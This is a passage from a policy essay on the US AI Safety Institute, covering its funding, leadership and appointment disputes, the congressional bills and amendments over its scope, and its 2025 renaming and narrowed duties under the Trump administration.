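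NIST also outlined a division of labor in the request. It wanted to evaluate AI for "characteristics like safety, security, and bias", but its plans for the institute mentioned dangerous capabilities, safety, security and watermarking. It listed help for organizations adopting the AI Risk Management Framework under a separate heading. But in the president's budget for the same year, the White House said the institute would put the framework into operation.

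Congress did not provide the increase. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's funding structure to the end of September, as Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025) explains. The institute's staff were also easy to dismiss, since most were still on probation in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's successor had an operating budget of $15 million in 2026, according to IFP, a think tank that considers this too little. FedScoop (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

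### Questions from the House Science Committee

The institute's plans for outside grants had drawn criticism before it had any money. On 14 December 2023, Lucas, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, and four other members wrote to Locascio about how NIST would choose its research partners. Three of the six were from each party. In extracts in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, they called findings in AI safety research "often self-referential" and said they lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They also saw "significant disagreement" in the field over "scope, taxonomies, and definitions".

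VentureBeat reported that the House lawmakers were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation. RAND is a large think tank with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard an AI catastrophe as one of the greatest dangers. NIST had announced no competitive process for the grants. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, the lawmakers wanted to avoid paying for research that did little to reduce risk, used invalid methods or was hidden by corporate secrecy. They asked for a briefing.

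Because the lawmakers used RAND as their example, their criticism fell mostly on researchers who worried about catastrophe. But they took no side on the institute's scope, and they praised NIST's older work on trustworthiness. They warned against hurry. Developing ways to evaluate successive language models for trustworthiness could "itself take years", they wrote, even without considering how people use the models in different sectors. They were right about the pace, as NIST did not publish its first draft guidance on uplift studies until almost three years later. This is awkward for supporters of a broad institute, because each additional sector lengthens a job that was already slow. It is about as awkward for supporters of a narrow one, because they wanted to concentrate on the subject with the least settled methods.

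Ten weeks later, Lofgren and two other signatories, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined the House request for $10 million. Their complaint was friendlier than Senator Ted Cruz's later charge of capture by industry.

### The leadership

Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi in February 2024. In the US Department of Commerce announcement, a White House official praised Kelly's understanding of how AI affects people and business. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April, lists the other five leaders.

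| Leader | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Worked on Biden's executive order at the White House; earlier helped to start and grow a company |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team; founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Social anthropologist; ran defense and intelligence research programs, including one on measuring trust |
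| Rob Reich | Senior advisor, for civil society | Stanford political scientist who works on ethics and technology |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Specialist in the social impact of technology; worked on the framework at NIST |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer; managed operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency |

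Christiano works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that score well. Companies use the technique both to make models refuse dangerous requests and to make them less insulting, so his best-known work is useful to both agendas. He had also started a project to test companies' frontier models from outside, which became METR, and few people had more relevant experience for the institute's testing work.

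The backgrounds of the seven appointees suggested a broad scope, since two had worked on the framework and Russell and Reich had backgrounds in social science and ethics. But the department told Christiano to design and run the tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern", while Russell, Reich and Latonero were to handle strategy, civil society and foreign partners. Tabassi was the main technical leader with a background in NIST's broader agenda. Chowdhury, who welcomed the appointment, called her "one of the most level-headed people I know".

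Below this level, the institute seems to have leaned further towards severe risk. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, wrote in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that its staff were mostly people who worried about catastrophe and gave little priority to bias or misinformation. This was Ball's impression, and he gave no count. It fits Kelly's remark at CSIS that she had teams of experts from "a lot of the leading safety labs".

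### Threats to resign

In March 2024, on the day Schumer announced the $10 million, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo had reportedly chosen him herself, and one source alleged that the agency had rushed his hiring through without anyone knowing.

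VentureBeat's story relied on at least two anonymous sources. It did not name any employee who planned to leave or say how many there were, and VentureBeat published it before hearing back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. The sources are enough to show that some people at NIST were unhappy, but they are weak evidence for the "internal crisis" that VentureBeat described. Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month.

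A tester's beliefs can lead him to exaggerate the dangers he finds or to look only for the dangers that worry him. Publishing the method guards against exaggeration, because others can repeat the work. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show no sign of exaggeration, since the institute found both models roughly as capable as those already on sale. The staff's fears about the choice of dangers were more reasonable, because a sound method does not prevent a tester from choosing too narrowly. But Biden's order had already directed NIST to work on weapons and cyberattacks, so those priorities did not have to come from Christiano.

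Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only person VentureBeat quoted by name on the appointment, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also wrote on social media that people should celebrate the quick hire, because the order's deadlines required one. But he understood the scientists' apprehension, saying that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research" and that evaluating general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He hoped that the institute would lean on NIST's strengths "rather than trying to remake what NIST's mission is", and that Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out the agency's best scientists.

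### Safety beyond the model

The president's advisory committee on AI, NAIAC, heard from experts on 5 March 2024 and concluded in May that safety has "technical and sociotechnical" sides, the second covering the people and organizations around a system. As examples, it cited the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in which human decisions and bureaucracy mattered as well as engineering. An AI system can also do harm without making any technical error, as when a language model writes a fluent phishing email for a fraudster.

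The committee wanted the government to fund tests in which people interact with AI systems, studies of how organizations handle safety, and studies of the systems' effects before and after release. Citing two of the researchers who had testified, it described the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative". It still counted preparing for such risks as part of safety, and it acknowledged that the evidence for evaluating AI was weak in general. The description "speculative" has held up least well for cyberattacks, where models improved quickly after the committee reported. Evidence about a disaster that nobody has yet caused will look speculative until it is too late to be useful, so a lack of past cases is a poor reason to wait.

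Civil society groups made a similar complaint about where attention was going. In a March 2024 letter to Raimondo, CDT and other organizations asked NIST to "foreground a broad view" of safety covering all algorithmic harms. Some signatories belonged to the institute's own consortium. Data & Society, which signed the letter, presented it in *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) as a response to the focus on "speculative 'existential' risks" in industry and government.

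The institute's July draft on misuse excluded bias and discrimination, which gave these critics something more specific to object to. Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* calls the exclusion a missed opportunity, because people can use models to promote violence against minorities and governments can use them to inflame social divisions. This is a good objection even to a draft limited to misuse, because someone who deliberately uses a model to stir up hatred of a minority is misusing it, just as someone who uses it to plan a cyberattack is.

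### Arguments for a narrower job

Researchers who wanted a tighter mandate mostly valued the institute and feared that it would take on too much. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, written early in Trump's second term, proposes an agency that would evaluate frontier models for "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further and recommends a larger successor with "a clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks". The British institute had narrowed its scope by then. In a 2025 statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, it said that it would not focus on bias.

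A more conservative view, summarized by the Center for a New American Security in August 2024 (CNAS 2024), was that NIST should not evaluate AI systems at all. Its proponents argued that NIST had succeeded by staying neutral and concentrating on measurement science, and that both the evaluation work and an "increasingly politicized" institute put that at risk. The objection applies to both the catastrophic-risk and trustworthy-AI agendas, since testing a commercial chatbot for bias is an evaluation, just like testing it for weapons-related risks.

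NIST had been evaluating AI for a long time. *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024) traces NIST's work on speech and speaker recognition to the 1990s and reports that the agency had studied bias in face recognition for decades. Evaluation alone had not damaged its reputation for neutrality, but choosing which harms to look for is more political, and skill at measurement does not settle that choice.

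### Shared methods and scarce people

Supporters of a broad institute expected work on one kind of harm to help with the other. NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which it wrote with the institute's successor, offers some evidence. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups commended the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, which helps in measuring any kind of harm. But according to EPIC, a privacy group that joined the comment, the groups found too little guidance on testing for discrimination, either in how a system treats people or in its results. They asked for separate benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice.

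General methods therefore carried over, but somebody still had to do the specialized work, just as the institute had needed biologists and security experts for its own tests. Shared methods are a good reason for one group of methodologists at NIST to serve both agendas, but they do not show that one small office should run every test.

The advisory committee was right that harm depends on use, but testing AI in use is expensive. An office with funding capped at $10 million could not have run many field tests on the scale that NIST planned for its ARIA program. The institute also could not see how customers used AI, whereas a civil rights agency can demand an employer's records.

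This reply is weaker for harms that show up in the model itself. For example, a tester can check before release whether a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English.

A broad agenda also attracted allies. In April 2024 more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The organizers included the Center for AI Safety, which focuses on catastrophic risk, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Both could support a request that covered safety, security and bias. It is hard to know whether this breadth helped or hurt with Congress, which in the end extended the previous year's arrangement. Basu quotes Ball's view that many Republicans had been "turned off" because they saw AI safety as a progressive cause, so attracting these allies may have lost some Republican support.

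The shortage of staff is the strongest practical argument for focus. Twenty-eight positions for all of NIST's AI work would not be enough to cover weapons, cyberattacks, hiring, lending, health care and policing. Someone had to choose among them, and a mission statement that listed everything did not help. One reply is that NIST could divide the work, and NIST (2026) now presents its AI work as two programs, one in the institute's successor and one in the Information Technology Laboratory. But both programs depend on the same shrinking agency, so a narrow institute protects work on wider harms only if someone funds the laboratory to do it.

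A shortage of staff and money also does not justify leaving out cheap tests. Salaries for the ten social scientists in NIST's request would have taken less than 3% of the $47.7 million increase, and the name-swapping test for job applications needs few people. In September 2024, the Institute for Advanced Study recorded a similar request from academics and advocates, who wanted social scientists involved in evaluating models.

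Supporters of a narrow focus also pointed, as Kelly had, to the government's security expertise, but most of that expertise belonged to the other agencies in the testing taskforce. NIST contributed measurement skill and a working relationship with the companies, both of which would have been equally useful for testing bias. The argument shows that the government had to do the weapons tests and that they deserved early priority, but not that they had to be the only tests.

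### Measuring to NIST's standard

NIST lists "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies, as VentureBeat noted. A measurement is traceable if a documented chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a reference standard. A shop's scale, for example, is accurate because someone checked it against a weight that someone else had checked against a better one. AI testing has no equivalent of the reference weight for either agenda, so the practical question is whether a test at least has answers that a tester can check.

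Some tests for catastrophic risk and some for broader trustworthiness have clear right answers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model either finds the hidden text or does not. In face recognition, the tester knows which photographs show the same person. Suppose software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different men and 1 in 2,000 pairs of different women. Its false match rate is five times as high for women, which shows that it works worse for them without relying on a theory of justice.

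Other tests lack such answers, for different reasons. Researchers have to use stand-in tasks for a biological weapons test. Engineers also use a stand-in when they heat a steel beam in a furnace to learn how a tower would behave in a fire, and Kaushik's worry about hypothetical risks would apply to them too. But engineers understand how beams combine into a building, while nobody has a comparable account of how a model's answers combine into an attack.

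Bias in hiring is hard to measure because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Civil rights groups raised a broader objection to technical measures of bias in *Comment of 20 Organizations In Response To NIST SP 1270* (2021), which responded to an early NIST draft. They criticized the draft's "narrow technical definitions" and called its focus on fixing the algorithm "dangerously idealistic". NIST's later framework partly answers them by tracing bias to more than data and algorithms. A measured gap is still useful when the definition is incomplete, because it shows people where to look for an explanation. Civil rights groups still saw a role for measurement. In the Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), a civil rights coalition asked NIST to build checks for civil rights violations into its testing standards.

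The institute could check answers best in tests on cyberattacks and on differences in accuracy between groups and languages. It tested cyberattacks but mostly left the accuracy differences to others, so it did not choose its first tests by how well it could check the answers.

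## How the institute's breadth became a political target

Civil rights groups complained that the institute did too little about bias. Some Republicans in Congress objected to the government taking up bias in AI at all. On 31 July 2024, they had a chance to act when the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178), a bill to write the institute into law. Without such a law, a new president could undo what the Biden administration had set up, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the institute's existence beyond 2024 was in some doubt.

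The committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, led the bill with Todd Young, a Republican. Their main opponent was Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican.

### Cruz's list of dangers

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* contains Cruz's prepared opening remarks, which include his account of the institute's origins. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their inventions as uniquely dangerous, although the existential dangers are "all theoretical" and nobody has seen such damage. In his account, their companies then place former employees in government to write frameworks and bills, and finally applaud a new bureaucracy that will stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, speeding up climate change and causing "the entire annihilation of the human race".

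Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it. He predicted that it would protect large companies from competition while innovation moved to China.

Cruz's list worked as ridicule because its items had so little in common. Listeners who thought human extinction was science fiction could dismiss concerns about bias too, and those who disliked officials deciding what counts as disinformation could extend that dislike to weapons testing. Cruz did not have to argue against each item separately. Vice President Harris had grouped much the same items in London, but she did so to give harms to individuals some of the urgency of catastrophe.

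Cruz did accept that there were "likely some risks" worth guarding against. He named cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which belong to the agenda on severe risks, and fake explicit images of real people, a wider harm on which he had a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He therefore sorted risks by whether the harm was already happening and whether a narrow law could deal with it, while the institute's supporters divided them into catastrophic and everyday ones.

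By that standard, the institute's work should have worried him less than it did. Its draft guidance on misuse, which the Commerce Department had published five days earlier, covered cyberattacks and abusive imagery but excluded bias and discrimination.

Cruz instead cited the Generative AI Profile, which the institute had not written. According to the transcript of a Forbes video of the session, he quoted its warnings about "misinformation", "environmental impacts" and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". He said the bill would establish "a radical AI safety institute" run by White House officials and people from big technology companies, with authority to make NIST's framework "the standard for regulating AI".

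Part of this criticism exaggerated something true, since Elizabeth Kelly had come from the White House and Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI. The claim about authority was wrong. The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) gives the institute the mission of helping others develop voluntary practices and grants no new enforcement powers. The original version from April told the institute to extend NIST's framework to generative AI, but the later list of functions omits that task. Cruz had a better point when he warned about other agencies adopting the framework, since they could make it binding.

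### What the committee rejected and accepted

Three of Cruz's amendments to the bill came to a vote, and all three failed. One would have prevented the government from imposing environmental assessments on AI developers, and another would have rescinded Biden's executive order. Each lost 14 to 12 along party lines.

The third amendment would have required both houses of Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on overseeing private AI companies. Cruz complained that the Commerce Department had made an agreement with the British AI Safety Institute and released almost no details. Cantwell replied that such a rule could delay even a modest agreement with Japan on testing aerospace materials. The amendment lost by 15 to 11, and Young voted with the Democrats. The law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) adds that Cruz also tried to remove the institute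 from the bill, but the senators did not vote on that during their debate.

A fourth Cruz amendment succeeded without any debate, because Klobuchar's motion to approve the bill already included it. It became section 304. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to forbid federal agencies to issue any rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen ideas. The first nine are general statements about race and sex, for example that one race is inherently superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist. The last four are about AI and other automated systems:

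- Designers should make these systems equitable, in a way that prevents disparate impacts on protected groups.
- Designers, developers or users should modify input data to prevent such impacts.
- They should assess disparate impact or equity before putting a system to use.
- Agencies should review input data to make sure that a system fits their own view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

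A practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but has worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended this. Hiring software that passes 24% of male applicants and 16% of female applicants could be an example. Section 304 would have barred NIST from advising employers, in the interest of equity, to check for such a gap before using the software. It would also have ruled out much of the Profile's advice on bias, such as resampling data. NIST usually defends its guidance as voluntary, but that would not have helped because the ban covered recommendations as well as rules.

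Another of the thirteen forbidden ideas was that anyone should be discriminated against because of race or sex. An agency could therefore have condemned deliberate discrimination but could not have recommended the most common statistical check for accidental discrimination. That check also helps uncover hidden deliberate discrimination.

The item on agencies reviewing data is different, because many people who support bias testing would not want officials to approve a chatbot's political content. But NIST's Profile advises companies to check their own data for bias, which does not involve officials in deciding what a model may say.

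The section did not affect work on severe harm. Elsewhere in the bill, the senators told NIST and the Department of Energy to run a testing program that would prioritize security vulnerabilities, including those related to offensive cyber capabilities and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If Congress had passed it in this form, the bill would have given the institute a legal basis and clearly mandated testing for severe risks, but it would also have barred every federal agency from recommending much of the work on bias.

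The Democrats had enough votes to defeat the amendment, as they had defeated the others, and none of them explained during the debate why they accepted it. They probably wanted to get the bill out of committee quickly and with Republican support. The committee had already pulled it from a session planned for May, and DLA Piper pointed out that little time remained before the November elections. The Democrats may also have hoped to remove the section later. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) records that the bill passed by voice vote, so no senator had to publicly vote for or against the final bill.

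The bill's sponsors had also narrowed the institute's job themselves. The April version included research on privacy and on explaining how AI systems work, and voluntary guidelines to keep AI from violating "privacy rights or other rights". None of this appears among the institute's functions in the later version, which refers to "reliable and secure" AI instead of "safe" AI. Work on detecting and labelling synthetic content remained. So the sponsors were removing harms that involve disputes about rights from the bill, independently of Cruz's amendment.

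### A center without "safety" in its name

The House Science Committee approved its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), on 11 September 2024. The bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability within NIST. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, called the institute the new center's "predecessor", according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024).

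The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, supported the bill but regretted the new name. She said the mission would not change and the renaming could cause confusion at home and abroad. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute also prefers the old name in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* of the two bills, because other countries use that name for similar bodies.

| | Senate bill, as the committee approved it | House bill, as the committee approved it |
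|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help others develop voluntary practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety |
| Privacy | No longer among the functions | Added by amendment |
| Synthetic content | Included | Not included |
| Government-wide ban on equity advice | Yes | No |
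| Funding | No amount stated | $10 million |

The senators kept "safety" in the name but left it out of the mission, while the House members did the reverse, so neither name was a reliable guide to what the office would have done.

The House session was much friendlier than the Senate's. Haley Stevens, a Democrat, proposed adding privacy and confidentiality to the center's areas of work, and nobody spoke against it. The committee also accepted a Democratic amendment to include labor organizations among the center's collaborators. On the same day, it approved two other bills. One was on screening orders for synthetic DNA to make biological attacks harder, and the other, which Lucas had sponsored with Lofgren, was to train experts in building trustworthy AI. The main disagreement was over the center's $10 million funding limit. Stevens argued for removing it but withdrew her amendment, and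 Lucas said that a bill without a limit would amount to "a blank check".

Obernolte emphasized that the center's standards would be voluntary and that a large consortium would inform its work. The center he described closely resembled the existing institute, but his description did not evoke speech codes or extinction.

Neither bill became law. The Senate bill reached the chamber's calendar on 18 December 2024 but went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The institute therefore had no law of its own to protect it when the new administration took office.

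### From platform to policy

The Republican Party adopted its election platform in July 2024. MeriTalk reported that the platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The complaint about innovation would apply to any burdensome regulation, whatever its purpose, while the complaint about ideology would apply even to voluntary advice on fairness.

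President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Ideological bias here means a political slant in a system's output, not the unfair treatment that NIST calls "harmful bias".

The first serious threat to the institute under Trump was a plan for layoffs at NIST, which had little to do with bias of either kind. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, close to 15% of its staff of about 3,400. Kelly had left earlier that month, and the administration had not taken any of the institute's staff to that month's AI summit in Paris.

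The plan was to dismiss employees still on probation, typically those in their first year, who included most of the new institute's staff. It would also have removed 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running federal support for semiconductor manufacturing, whose work had nothing to do with fairness or extinction. The breadth of the cuts suggests that they were not designed to punish the institute.

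The reported plan also fit poorly with what Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had told senators at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. He praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). He favored "a light-touch model" based on standards, like the one NIST had used in cybersecurity. The institute arguably fit that approach, since it issued voluntary guidance and tested models by agreement.

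The change in March was aimed more clearly at the institute's agenda. Early that month, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of their research agreement, as Wired first reported. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The old agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, while the new one told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

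Smith, who directs a research program on responsible AI at Berkeley, objected that unfairness in AI is a matter of measurement. In one study, she and her colleagues sent ChatGPT messages in ten varieties of English. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, its replies to the other varieties showed 9% less comprehension and were 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending. Worse service for a customer who writes in Indian English is a problem regardless of anyone's politics.

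She was right that such gaps can be measured, but the administration could have answered that political slant can be measured with much the same technique. A tester could adapt the name-swapping test for job applications by changing a politician's party in a question. Both tests raise the question of which baseline is fair, since two politicians may differ in ways that justify different answers. The new agreement therefore kept the institute's partners in value-laden work instead of limiting them to weapons and cyberattacks. It replaced work on one kind of bias with work on another, and dropped both "AI fairness" and "AI safety", the phrase that people worried about catastrophe were most attached to.

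Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, government scientists and their partners were starting to feel the effects of the directive on ideological bias. NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation. The new instruction put that reputation at some risk, as critics from the other side thought the old instruction had.

### The charge of censorship

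Disinformation, one item in Cruz's list, grew into the main accusation. Republicans had first developed the argument against other agencies. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Hageman describes two reports by a House subcommittee on which she served as a Republican. One, from February 2024, accused the National Science Foundation of paying for AI tools to censor online speech. The follow-up that December, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accused the federal government of seeking control over AI itself.

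On 7 March 2025, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) cited the December report in a request for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for messages between the institute's staff and consortium members, and other institute documents, that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", or any word beginning "homogeniz". The last term probably came from the Profile, which lists "harmful bias or homogenization" among its twelve risks. Like Cruz, the group was associating the Profile's ideas with the institute.

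Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as saying, without giving an example, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

It is hard to find censorship or regulation in the institute's record, since it could not regulate and its security work consisted mainly of testing models. The closest it came to limiting speech was advising developers to stop models from helping with weapons or producing sexual images of children, and Lutnick presumably did not object to that advice. A critic could fairly object to what NIST's Profile says about false or misleading content, because officials may define misinformation wrongly or to suit themselves. But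 NIST had not presented that part of the Profile as a matter for the institute's security testing.

*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, published later by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, makes a more careful version of the argument. It concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created without opposition in 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The committee accuses CISA of later pressing social media companies to act against lawful posts about elections. CISA officials deny that they ever censored anyone, according to MeriTalk. If the accusation is right, a narrow security mission does not stop an agency from policing speech, because officials can describe almost any speech as a security problem.

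This explains the phrase "under the guise of national security" better than anything the institute did. It also implies that narrowing the institute would not protect it from political attack. Even after the renaming, the committee asked Congress for guardrails to keep the new center, "formerly known as the AI Safety Institute", from curtailing speech.

### Was breadth the cause?

The institute's breadth gave critics their most effective rhetoric, but the attack had several other possible causes. The Biden administration had created the institute, many Republicans opposed regulating AI, some suspected that large companies were behind the whole effort, and some did not believe in catastrophic risk. Almost every speech mixes these explanations, so what Republicans voted for and what the new administration kept are better evidence for telling them apart.

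The institute's tie to Biden does not seem to have been decisive, because some senators who wanted to rescind his order also wanted to keep the institute. Young and two other Republicans on the committee, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, voted for Cruz's amendment to rescind the order while sponsoring the bill to make the institute permanent. Blackburn's office publicized her role in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), which puts her name first. The institute also kept its name for more than four months after Trump revoked the order.

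The institute's connection with Biden still mattered. It helps explain why the change came in 2025 and why a new secretary would want to rename the institute, but it explains less about which parts of the work he kept.

Opposition to regulation accounts for more of what Republicans said. It was Cruz's main theme, and Lutnick mentioned regulations alongside censorship. It also explains why Obernolte and Lucas were so careful to describe their center as voluntary. Republicans have remained willing to have NIST run voluntary programs on AI failures. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a program in which people could report flaws in AI systems to the agency.

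But a general dislike of regulation cannot explain section 304. Cruz's amendment let agencies recommend precautions against cyberattacks but forbade them to recommend tests for disparate impact. Companies could ignore either recommendation, so his objection must have been to the content of the advice.

Cruz could point to support from large AI companies as grounds for fearing that they would capture the institute. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill in the week of the vote. This evidence is ambiguous on its own, because companies might support an institute to keep out competitors or because they want a competent government body to deal with. Cantwell also produced a letter of support from more than 40 companies and organizations, including Palantir, a defense contractor, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group with no obvious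 interest in protecting the largest AI companies.

The senators did respond to the complaint about company insiders. Section 305 of the bill would have required non-federal employees working on AI for an agency under the act to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions. Inspectors general would have checked every year who was paying these people.

In 2025, Lutnick made the new center the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. An administration mainly worried about the industry's influence over the institute would have put more distance between the two. The accusation that the industry had captured the institute was useful against the Biden administration, but it does not seem to have guided what the next one did.

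Disbelief in catastrophic risk also explains only part of the outcome. Testing for the gravest dangers survived, though it should have been cut first if Republicans had generally shared Cruz's view that those dangers were theoretical. Lutnick's department told the renamed center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which the institute had also emphasized. FedScoop wrote that the center's main role appeared to be "more or less the same".

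The word "demonstrable" reflects some of Cruz's skepticism. The institute's strategic vision had included risks to human control of AI, but the department left these out of the center's duties. The department's one reference to AI systems behaving covertly concerned foreign products, in which an adversary might have planted a back door. So the new administration accepted that people could do enormous harm with AI, but was much less interested in the possibility that AI systems might do it on their own.

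Republican opposition was concentrated on two subjects, equity between groups and misinformation, where critics thought officials would be imposing their own politics. The wider harms were dropped and the tests for severe ones stayed, as one would expect if breadth itself were the target, but Republicans did not object to every wider harm. Nobody on the House committee spoke against adding privacy, the Senate bill kept synthetic content, and Cruz wanted a law against fake explicit images. The administration even added a wider harm when it told researchers to work on ideological bias.

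These subjects were a small part of the institute's work. Most of the evidence that critics used came from the Profile, and the censorship charge had first been made against other agencies. A narrower institute might therefore have been attacked anyway, because it was the most visible name in federal AI policy. But Harris and Kelly had both described AI safety broadly enough to include these subjects. If they had consistently assigned those subjects to the rest of NIST, Cruz would have had a harder time holding the institute responsible for the Profile.

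Britain's AI Safety Institute had also covered bias and misinformation as well as weapons. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and misinformation from its work, although it had no Biden order to repeal and faced no equivalent of Cruz's amendment. This suggests that the American institute might have narrowed its work somewhat towards security even without the partisan fight. The comparison is rough, though, because the British decision came only days after Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation at the Paris summit, and the British government may have been adjusting to the new American administration.

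## What happened to each agenda after 2025

The center that replaced the institute in June 2025 has six published duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed them when Howard Lutnick announced the new name, and NIST's November 2026 web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has nearly the same list. Comparing the duties with the strategic vision of May 2024 shows how much of each agenda the Trump administration kept.

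| Subject | Strategic vision, 2024 | Successor's duties, since 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to companies' models | Testing, including before release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Examples of what to test for | Examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Guidance for developers | Practices of AI safety | Guidelines on the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
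| Individual rights | In the mission and in the plans for testing | Absent | Dropped |
| Human oversight and control of AI | An example of what to test for | Absent | Dropped |
| Harms from existing systems | Joint work with NIST's laboratories | Absent | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a goal | Their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
| Other governments | A network of safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Replaced |

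Three of the center's six duties now concern other countries. The institute wanted shared ways of measuring risk, but the center is to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The two versions of the list differ by one small edit. In 2025 the department named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, home of the Generative AI Profile and the ARIA program, as a partner in two of the duties. The 2026 page lists "NIST staff" instead in both places. The change may be only editorial, since the laboratory still leads the AI Risk Management Framework.

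### Two changes of name

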